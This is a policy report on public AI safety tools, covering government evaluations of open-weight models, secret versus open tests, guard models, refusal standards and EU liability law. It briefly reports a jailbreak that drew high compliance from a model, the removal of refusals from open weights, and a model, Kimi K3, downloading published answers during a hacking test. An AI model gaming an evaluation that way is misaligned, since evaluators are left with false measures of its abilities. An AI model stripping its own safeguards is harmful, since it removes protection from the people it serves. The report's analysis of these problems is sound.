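CAISI had paid more attention to safeguards in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This difference between the models as supplied matters less for a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals from American open-weight models too.

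The agency's next report, in late 2025, covered the capability, censorship and popularity of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but said it lagged behind leading American ones. CAISI also found that the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures are useful to a company that needs accurate answers about Chinese politics, but they don't measure whether the model helps with crime.

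CAISI's framing calls for some caution because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Its summary of K2 emphasises the lag, although in CAISI's own results K2 had the best score of seven models on one mathematics test and beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on most of the others. The scores seem more trustworthy than the emphasis, since CAISI published K2's weak and strong results side by side. UK AISI's role as a partner on K3 also adds credibility, because Britain has less reason to want American models to win.

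### The voluntary framework

President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

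The order doesn't mention open weights, and it defines a covered model by its hacking ability. The exclusion came later, in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August and presented it to companies on 4 August.

People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gave a similar account and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies most likely to be affected. The White House was still keeping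 the text secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government doesn't appear to have given a public reason for the exclusion. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework is a way to cooperate with developers before release and was never the right tool for K3. This explains why it wouldn't cover Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer, but not why officials exempted American companies such as Nvidia, which could give the government a model privately before publishing the weights, just as OpenAI can.

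Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered another explanation, that the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition. Nvidia may also have had influence. Its staff took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive had met Trump the week before, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Neither fact shows that Nvidia asked for the exemption or that officials granted it because of Nvidia.

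The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. Developers can't recall open weights, so a test can keep dangerous ones from spreading only if it comes before release. If American open-weight models aren't yet strong enough at hacking to need a review, the capability threshold would have excluded them without a special exemption.

Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models to the policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

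### Secret tests and open harnesses

In late July NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced a separate project called the AI Technology Evaluation. It will grade models in selected areas using data that NIST keeps private, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Britain takes the opposite approach with Inspect and its public collection of tests.

The main argument for secrecy is that models can learn the answers to public tests. Suppose a model can genuinely answer 60% of a set of questions, but 30% of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be

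$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 72\%$$

A private test of equal difficulty would give the correct figure of 60%. An agent with internet access may also be able to find answers it never saw in training. In August a security company reported that K3 had downloaded published answers during one of UK AISI's public hacking tests. UK AISI blamed the company's set-up, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026).

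Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks. Users of Inspect Evals found broken tests because they could run them and read the logs. If a private test contains a wrong answer or a badly configured tool, only the agency's staff can find the mistake. A developer with a poor score may not be able to tell what to fix, and a bank can't rerun the test on the version of the model it has adapted for its customers.

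Open weights make it easier for an agency to keep its test questions private. To test a hosted model, the agency normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer might keep them. With open weights, it can download the model and run the tests on its own machines.

An agency could release the software, the marking rules and a sample of old questions, keep the current questions private, and let a second institute check the results. The White House framework is much more secretive, because the public can't read even its rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works".

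### What a test can change after release

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published K3's weights under its own custom licence. After that, the assessment could influence only how people responded to K3.

The results are of limited use to the bank choosing a model for its chatbot. A customer service assistant doesn't need to be good at hacking, and the assessment doesn't show how K3 responds to a distressed customer. But the results do give the bank reason not to rely on K3's own refusals if the chatbot can run code or reach internal systems.

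Governments can use test results when they decide what to buy or allow. The Trump administration has considered several measures against Chinese models, according to Axios. One would let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would be official advice against using them. In Britain, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against a ban because it would hurt companies that can't afford the leading American models. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

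*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the American government pay developers for open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. A public test would then have more effect than it does now, because a developer would lose money by failing it. The test would have to cover safeguards as well as capability, which most of the K3 assessment did not.

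Defenders probably gain the most from the K3 results. The networks K3 managed to attack were small and weakly protected, and owners of such networks now know that a freely available model can sometimes attack them without an expert. The June order already directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The assessment is a good reason to do both quickly. Criminals can also learn from it which open-weight model to try, though they could probably have learned that from other benchmarks.

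A test can also affect a developer's next model. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish that model's weights too, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The assessment may have contributed to this, as may wider alarm about AI-powered attacks at the time. How long the reduction lasts will depend on whether Moonshot removed knowledge from the model or only trained it to refuse. Copies of K3 that people have already downloaded can still do everything the institutes measured in July.

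## How the tools are used and maintained, and whether the state should supply them

A public tool needs people to run it and someone to keep it up to date, whereas a government test like the one of Kimi K3 ends when the report comes out. Of the tools described so far, the British harness Inspect has the strongest record of use and maintenance. Most of the refusal datasets and guard models have few known users beyond the organisations that made them.

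### The cases side by side

The dates below are for the latest public version on record. The last column gives a download count only where there is no better evidence.

| Tool | Kind | Supplier | Maintainer | Last update | Best evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Evaluation harness | UK AISI | UK AISI staff and Meridian Labs | September 2026 | CAISI, METR and Apollo Research use it |
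| Inspect Evals | Collection of tests | UK AISI and partners | Generality Labs | 2026 | CAISI built its version of a hacking test on it |
| AI Safety Evaluation Environment | Evaluation tool | J-AISI | J-AISI | September 2025 | A task force of technology companies tried it |
| Moonshot (original version) | Evaluation tool | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA | AI Verify Foundation | February 2026 | DataRobot is a development partner |
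| Deep Ignorance | Training-data filter | UK AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford | EleutherAI hosts it | 2025 | Other researchers retested its models |
| AnswerCarefully | Refusal data | NII and RIKEN | NII | July 2026 | NII trained its own models on it |
| SEA-LION SECURE | Model with refusal training | GovTech | GovTech | February 2025 | 2 downloads in a month |
| LionGuard 2 | Guard model | GovTech | GovTech | November 2025 | GovTech runs it for government agencies |
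| SEA-Guard | Guard model | AI Singapore | AI Singapore | February 2026 | 215 downloads of the largest size in a month |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard model | OpenAI | OpenAI | October 2025 | Thousands of downloads a month |
| Osprey and Coop | Moderation software | ROOST | ROOST | June 2026 (Coop) | Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey |

Inspect is the only one of the nine public tools with several known users outside its own government. AnswerCarefully and LionGuard each have one substantial known user, the body or government that made them.

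### Who releases what

Safety institutes seem to release mostly evaluation software and leave refusal training and classifiers to other public bodies and companies. Seven of the nine public tools fit this pattern. The British and Japanese institutes released Inspect, Inspect Evals and the Japanese evaluation tool, while GovTech, AI Singapore and NII released the refusal data, the tuned model and both guard models. The exceptions are Moonshot, an evaluation tool that didn't come from a safety institute, and the Deep Ignorance filter, a safeguard that UK AISI helped build.

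Nine tools from three countries are a small sample, and Inspect and Inspect Evals are closely related. The division is also blurry in Japan, where NII is a partner of the safety institute. A simpler explanation, that public bodies publish what they already needed for their own work, fits most of the cases. UK AISI tests models, NII trains them, and GovTech has chatbots to protect.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would keep roughly this division of labour. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, they argue that safety institutes should set risk thresholds and document test methods, and they expect developers to build the safeguards.

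### Downloads of a guard model and the model it protects

OpenAI's models allow a rough estimate of how often people who download a model also download a guard for it. In April 2026, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face listed these downloads for the previous month:

| Size | gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | Guard downloads per 1,000 of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 42,900 | 7.35 million | 5.8 |
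| 120 billion parameters | 50,400 | 4.34 million | 11.6 |

Across both sizes, that is about 8 guard downloads for every 1,000 of gpt-oss. But the rate isn't stable. By late August, the larger guard model's monthly downloads on Hugging Face had fallen by 89%, to 5,595. If gpt-oss-120b had stayed at its April level, the rate for that size would have dropped from 11.6 to 1.3 per 1,000. Downloads of the smaller gpt-oss did hold steady in the spring, with 7.39 million in May, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*.

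A few automated systems probably stopped requesting the guard model over the summer, which is more likely than nine in ten users giving it up. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for a particular small file in the model's folder, including requests that only check the file without fetching it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user.

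A developer whose test system starts 100 fresh machines a day, each requesting the file once, adds 3,000 downloads a month. A bank that downloads the model once and uses it to screen a million messages a month adds one download in the first month and possibly none after that. The download count also excludes copies downloaded from other sites, such as the 8,200 from LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page.

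Even a perfect count of users wouldn't show how many gpt-oss products have a guard. One copy of gpt-oss-safeguard can screen several models, including closed ones, or posts on a forum that has no chatbot. A company that runs gpt-oss may also prefer another guard. Still, the low rate suggests that most people who download gpt-oss don't routinely download its companion guard too.

Measuring deployment requires counting the live products that use a guard and the messages it screens. GovTech is well placed to do this for LionGuard because government agencies use the guard through GovTech's platform.

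### The case for public supply

The economic argument for state supply is that a good safety tool benefits many organisations that didn't pay for it. Suppose it costs £500,000 a year to keep a Malay fraud filter current, and the filter is worth £20,000 a year to each of 100 companies. Together they would gain £2 million a year, but no single company would pay for the filter. It also benefits the people it saves from fraud, who may not be customers of any company involved.

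OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral already give away guard models, and ROOST distributes free safety software. But a free release doesn't come with a promise of help. OpenAI, for example, doesn't debug or support open-weight models that other people host, and sends users to community forums and the issue trackers of whatever software they run.

Neglected languages seem to be a stronger argument for state supply. A company selling filters worldwide has little reason to spend much on Singlish, and LionGuard 2 clearly beat the commercial filters on it. This advantage may not last, though, because newer guard models such as Qwen3Guard have narrowed the gap.

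Public bodies may therefore do more lasting good by publishing local test questions and training data than classifiers. Large companies can use a public dataset to improve their next release, whereas a public classifier has to compete with that release. AnswerCarefully and RabakBench already serve this purpose to some extent. Such data can't always be published, however. GovTech withheld most of LionGuard's training texts for privacy and copyright reasons.

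Public supply can also make users less dependent on vendors. A bank choosing a model has good reason to want a test the seller didn't write, and Inspect can run the same test on models from competing companies. The public guard models are less independent. LionGuard 2 needs OpenAI to process every message, and the largest SEA-Guard builds on Google's Gemma. In both cases, the state decides what counts as harmful but relies on a company for most of the technology.

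### Duplication and slow updates

Singapore has two public guard models, two benchmarks for testing them and an evaluation tool, while Britain and Japan have their own evaluation tools. Some of this duplication is useful. The SEA-SafeguardBench paper pointed out a weakness in RabakBench, and a compliance manager in Tokyo and a research engineer in London need different tools. A common format for questions and marking rules would prevent some of the rest, because a test written for one tool would then run in the others.

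Slow updates are a more serious problem for guard models. LionGuard's public copies went at least nine months without an update, even though Singlish slang changes quickly. Companies don't reliably update their models faster, since gpt-oss-safeguard still appears to be the "research preview" that OpenAI released in October 2025.

Upkeep seems to depend more on whether the supplier's own staff rely on the public copy than on whether the supplier is a government or a company. UK AISI's engineers run Inspect every day, so they notice when it breaks. GovTech's users get LionGuard through an internal service, so the public copy can become outdated without affecting them.

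### Unstable budgets and the CVE scare

A tool that depends on government money can lose it at short notice, as nearly happened in 2025 to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, pays the non-profit MITRE to run the programme, which gives known software flaws their reference numbers. Security teams around the world use these numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw.

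In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that its CVE contract was about to end with no renewal in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* put its value at $57.8 million and its expiry date at 16 April. CISA extended the contract by 11 months, hours before it was due to lapse. The agency was under political pressure to shrink at the time, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

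Hartman, a CISA official, disputed that money was the cause. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, he called it a "contract administration issue" and said the service had never stopped. That may be true, but users had only about a day to consider what they would do without the service. On a mailing list for open-source security, Behlendorf (2025), in *CVE program averts swift end*, predicted that it would be a long time before anyone could take American government funding for upkeep for granted.

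The scare also prompted people to look for alternatives. A member of the programme's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, and a security centre in Luxembourg launched a decentralised numbering scheme, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported. RSIS, in Singapore, warned against worldwide dependence on a single registry in *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025).

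The American government kept paying for the programme, but it took a public alarm to expose how fragile the arrangement was. The funding later became more secure. The programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social. CISA appears to have moved the programme from discretionary spending to a protected line in its budget, according to ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis*.

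Most AI safety tools would survive a gap in funding better than a registry that must constantly issue new numbers. If Britain stopped funding Inspect, existing copies would still run, and outsiders could legally continue the project. It would gradually get worse as models and other software changed. A guard model would also keep running, but it would miss more and more new slang. Users might not notice, because an outdated filter still returns high-confidence scores.

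### State power over what models refuse

A government that supplies refusal training also gains some influence over what models won't discuss. China has gone much further in this direction than Britain, Japan or Singapore. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025, Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, includes target refusal rates.

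Under its test method, a company offering an AI service writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. A tester then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. With 300 of each, that means at least 285 correct refusals and at most 15 mistaken ones. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% would fail the first requirement by chance more than 40% of the time, so companies have reason to aim for a higher rate.

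As a piece of test design, this is sensible, because a model that refuses everything would fail.

The problem is that the model has to refuse questions on 17 risks, which include terrorism, pornography and discrimination, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the "national image". A single refusal rate combines all of them, so readers can't tell from it whether a model is good at refusing to help terrorists or at avoiding criticism of the government.

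Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system and history. A separate test checks that at least 90% of a model's answers contain none of 31 risks, including the political ones. The standard therefore affects what models say about politics as well as what they refuse. An introduction to the English translation of the standard's 2024 predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, describes some of these rules as specific to China's tightly censored internet.

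The 95% and 5% figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", and a GB/T standard is officially a recommendation. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, companies in practice have to comply if the regulator relies on the standard. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete hard and often update their models.

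The standard applies to companies that offer a service to the public, so it doesn't seem to cover publishing weights alone. But some companies, such as DeepSeek, do both. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and people abroad who download its models' weights may also get refusals it added to meet Chinese rules. The weakness of refusal training is an advantage here, because users who can remove a refusal to help with crime can also remove a refusal to discuss politics, which they couldn't do with somebody else's chatbot.

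The Japanese and Singaporean tools are voluntary, and developers can leave out examples they disagree with, which makes the tools very different from a regulator's target. They still reflect official views, since LionGuard follows Singaporean law and the newest AnswerCarefully questions include official Japanese positions where relevant. A government could also make a voluntary dataset compulsory later, such as by buying only models trained on it.

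Public bodies can reduce this risk by publishing the full list of categories, letting users switch each one off, and separating questions about crime and self-harm from those about politics. They could also learn about upkeep from the Chinese standard, under which companies should update their lists of banned keywords at least weekly and their test questions at least monthly. None of the public safeguards in the table has a public record of updates that frequent.

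### How SELinux won acceptance

People can come to rely on a security tool even if they distrust the government agency that made it. SELinux, a security system for the open-source operating system Linux, lets an administrator decide which files, devices and network connections each program may use. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, developed it with outside partners, and the code became public in December 2000, according to O'Reilly's *SELinux History*.

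Before accepting the NSA's SELinux code, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wanted a modular framework that could support different security systems, according to Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux*. The early version of SELinux also stored its labels in a way that required changes to every type of file system. Red Hat and volunteers did much of the reworking alongside the NSA, and SELinux became part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2003. Android later adopted it, according to Softpedia's *NSA Has Legitimate Code Running in Linux Kernel and Android*.

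In 2023 SELinux removed the NSA's name from its code. Smalley explained in *selinux* that the NSA still helped with maintenance, but SELinux had long had a wide community of developers. Moore (2023), the maintainer, called it "a true community project" in *SELinux patches for v6.6*. Phoronix's *SELinux In Linux 6.6 Removes References To Its Origins* noted that some open-source enthusiasts had questioned the NSA's involvement after various scandals, but SELinux had stayed in Linux for nearly 20 years.

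Inspect is the AI tool most like SELinux, because outsiders can read its code, change it and add their own components. A guard model is harder to trust because reviewers can't read its weights and see what it will miss, whereas they could read the NSA's changes line by line. A server's owner controls SELinux and usually wants it on, but the person controlling an open-weight model's safeguards may be misusing the model and want them off.

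SELinux entered the Linux kernel about three years after its public release. That was fast enough for an operating system people would use for decades, but a refusal-trained copy of an AI model, such as SECURE, can be outdated within months.

### Building tools or paying maintainers

A government can have its own staff build a tool, as UK AISI did with Inspect, or pay outsiders to maintain one, as it did with Inspect Evals. Having staff build the tool works well when the agency uses it itself or has material that others can't hold, such as the images needed to train a classifier to detect newly made child abuse material. But the agency puts its own priorities first, and outside users can't do much if it stops updating the public version.

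Paying maintainers looks cheap by comparison. Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 for three months of work on Inspect Evals, or about £212,000 a year. If that paid for the 1.2 full-time staff it had at the time, the three it wanted would have cost roughly £530,000 a year. Outside maintainers can also keep working on a project after a government loses interest, if they have other funding.

Such funding is often short-term. Arcadia Impact needed private donations to cover a shortfall, and a different non-profit now runs the collection. It is also hard to hire a good engineer on a three-month budget. A grant lasting several years, with agreed times for fixing bugs and retesting, would address much of this. A second funder would also help keep the work going if one contract expired.

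For shared test software and datasets, grants of this kind seem better value than building everything inside government, because many outsiders can do the work. For guard models, the choice between grants and government development matters less than a commitment to regular retraining, which neither kind of funding guarantees.

### What developers and researchers ask for

Recent proposals from an AI company, a think tank and a policy writer focus on how developers release models and what governments reward. State-built refusal data and guard models aren't among their main recommendations.

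Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that developers test what a model can do, including after someone removes its safeguards, and widen access in stages. A developer might start with monitored access through its own servers, then offer fine-tuning there, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. Defenders would get early access so that they could fix weaknesses.

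The company ran internal tests on its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, had four outside organisations test them, and ran a fine-tuning study designed to bring out their most dangerous abilities. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, had said it would build all its new tests in Inspect. Inkling, an open-weight model, may therefore have been tested with a British public tool before release.

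Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison is reasonable for one release but a poor rule for a whole industry. If each of ten releases is slightly more dangerous than the one before, all ten can pass even though the last is much more dangerous than the first. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss on similar grounds in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calling the comparison "a moving target".

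Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models. In the fuller report, they suggest that developers offer the riskiest models only to vetted researchers, and they say some models may never be safe to release. They ask public and charitable funders to support research on safeguards that survive tampering. They also want governments to track AI-related incidents and prepare for attacks, since no safeguard will stop all misuse. The report says that safety tools should stay affordable for critical public services, which is probably the closest it comes to arguing for public supply.

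Hedlin proposes that the American government promise developers tens of billions of dollars for safe open-weight models, paying only on delivery and taking no shares in the companies. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would favour secure American open-weight ones. Hedlin also suggests that closed-model companies sell "distillation rights", which would let American open-weight developers legally train on the closed models' outputs.

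Payment on delivery protects taxpayers from funding failures, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe enough. Safety institutes could set that threshold, as Özcan and colleagues want them to, and harnesses like Inspect could run the tests. The scheme would also need to pay for maintenance, because a developer paid in full on delivery could then stop work on the model. It could, for example, hold back part of the money until the developer had fixed problems found after release.

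## Who is responsible when a public body supplies the safeguard

Public bodies usually publish safety tools without promising that they work. If a tool fails and someone is hurt, European law puts most of the responsibility on the company that sold the product, even if others made both the model and the safeguard.

Suppose a firm in Ireland with eight staff sells households an advice app for €5 a month. The firm downloaded an 8-billion-parameter model that a Chinese company had published under the Apache 2.0 licence. It fine-tuned the model on a refusal dataset from one public body and added a guard model from another. The app tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. The refusal training doesn't prevent this answer, the guard model labels it safe, and the customer ends up in hospital.

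### What the model's developer owes

The EU's AI Act has rules for the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

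A model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of that total, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

If the Chinese company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

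so the model is well over the line and the company is its provider. According to the European Commission (2025), a company can be a provider even if it is based outside the EU and charges nothing, as long as it supplies the model as part of a commercial activity. Uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU is enough.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists a provider's main duties:

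- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The Chinese company must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, neither of which would have helped the customer. To qualify for the exemption, it must also publish basic information about what the model can and can't do, which the Irish firm can read.

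The exemption depends on the licence as well as on free weights. The Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or redistribution, or that add conditions once a product has a certain number of users. Apache 2.0 qualifies. Meta's Llama 3 licence, which also covers SEA-LION SECURE, appears not to, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The developer can sell optional hosting or support without losing the exemption.

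The firm needs to check the licence for another reason. If the Chinese company had clearly excluded the EU, the Commission would treat the Irish firm as the model's provider once it sold the app there. The firm's eight people would then have to document a model they didn't train, and they would probably be breaching its licence too.

### The limit for systemic-risk models

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 14 times the figure for the model in the example. The Commission can also classify a smaller model this way if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence isn't enough to excuse such a model from its obligations.

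The model's provider must test it, including with adversarial prompts, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. A public refusal dataset could help reduce the risks, but the provider can't use it to argue that the model should be classified as less dangerous, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for escaping the classification. That seems right for open-weight models, because anyone can remove the safeguard after release.

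The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

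### Whether fine-tuning makes the firm a provider

The Irish firm changed the model, so it might have become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guide is whether the change used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A third of $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. If the firm fine-tuned the model on 500 million tokens, it used

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{8}) = 2.4 \times 10^{19}$$

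operations, or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Because the model has the same number of parameters before and after, the test amounts to comparing quantities of text. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ floating-point operations. The firm's tuning is still less than a thousandth of that. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't settle whether several smaller changes add up, but the firm doing the tuning would need to repeat it 10,000 times before that question mattered.

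The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider. Those who do become providers have to document only their own changes. This helps small firms use public refusal data, since they don't have to take on the original developer's paperwork.

The same rule is just as lenient towards people who make a model more dangerous. Deep Ignorance describes training models on about 550 billion tokens, then using up to 305 million tokens of biology papers to restore the knowledge that had been filtered out. The threshold for those models would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times the amount of biology text used. Removing ordinary refusals takes far less text than restoring filtered knowledge.

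The Commission calls its one-third compute threshold an "indicative criterion". The broader test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could treat someone who restores dangerous knowledge as a provider. But its FAQ presents the compute threshold as the specific test, so it is hard to predict when the broader test would apply. Whatever the threshold, someone who anonymously uploads a model with its safeguards removed is unlikely to file documentation.

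### What the public suppliers owe

The two public bodies have very few duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give the system's provider. A household advice app isn't normally high-risk, so this duty wouldn't apply. It could apply if a bank used the same components to assess people's creditworthiness, which the Act treats as high-risk.

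Even then, the Act exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Recital 89 says these suppliers should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets, but doesn't require them to.

Inspect should qualify for this exemption because it has an MIT licence. AnswerCarefully and LionGuard 2 would not if courts define open source for tools as the Commission does for models, because AnswerCarefully's terms prohibit redistribution and LionGuard 2's published weights are only for research and public-interest purposes. A public body that restricts its tool out of caution could therefore have more legal duties than one that lets anyone use its tool for any purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has a suitable licence but might count as a general-purpose model, since it is a tuned version of one.

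Public bodies can also be providers of models, because the Act's definition includes public authorities. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats its coordinator as the provider. That might apply to Japan's NII, which hosts the LLM-jp consortium. Training a model the size of LLM-jp's largest, which has 172 billion parameters, passes $10^{23}$ operations after only about 97 billion tokens. NII could argue that it isn't engaged in a commercial activity. GovTech has a simpler argument for SECURE, because it tuned an existing model on too little data to come near the threshold.

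### What the seller owes

The Irish firm bears the duties that matter most to the injured customer. The AI Act exempts some open-source AI systems, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. The firm therefore has to make sure its customers know they are dealing with an AI.

If it later changed the app's purpose to something high-risk, it would take on much heavier duties, including formal checks before sale. Those rules start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

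None of this compensates the customer for the hospital bill. The main route to compensation is the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured customer has to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the firm was careless. A court can presume that the app was defective if the firm refuses an order to hand over relevant evidence.

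Customers can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, but not for purely financial losses. A customer who lost their savings because of a bank chatbot's advice would need to rely on another law.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The public refusal dataset and guard model may well qualify, although restrictive licences could again be a problem. Under the directive's preamble, a company that builds non-commercial free software into a product it sells is liable for harm caused by a defect in that software, and the people who gave the software away are not. The Irish firm is then responsible for the guard model's mistake as if it had written the model itself.

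The Chinese developer's liability is less clear. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the seller, but courts still have to decide whether giving away weights to attract customers to a paid service counts as commercial, and whether weights without the training code and data count as open-source software. Even if the customer won, it might be difficult to collect the money in China, so most customers would sue the firm instead.

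The firm also has to keep the app safe after selling it. It can be liable for harm caused by a missing safety update if providing the update was within its control. If the public body stops maintaining the guard model, the firm may need to retrain it, find a replacement or stop selling the app. A long gap between updates, like LionGuard's, is a legal risk for anyone who sells a product that relies on the tool.

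### "As is" licences

The firm can't easily pass the cost back to its suppliers. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two of the most common open-source licences, provide software "as is", with no warranty and no liability for damage except where the law requires it. AI Singapore's terms for SEA-Guard contain a similar disclaimer.

The injured customer never agreed to any of these licences, and the directive bars companies from using contract terms to escape liability to an injured person. The disclaimers mostly determine which of the developer, the public bodies and the firm pays, and they leave the cost with the firm.

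The customer could try suing one of the public bodies for negligence under national law. The customer would have to show that the body owed a duty of care to somebody it had never dealt with, and a foreign public body might claim immunity. The case would be stronger if the body knew about a serious fault and kept recommending the tool.

Licences are also a weak way to control what users do with a model. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

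### California and New York

American state laws place their duties on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those with open weights. That threshold is about 139 times the number of operations used to train the model in the example. Developers of covered models must publish information about each model when they release it, including its intended uses and any restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

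New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

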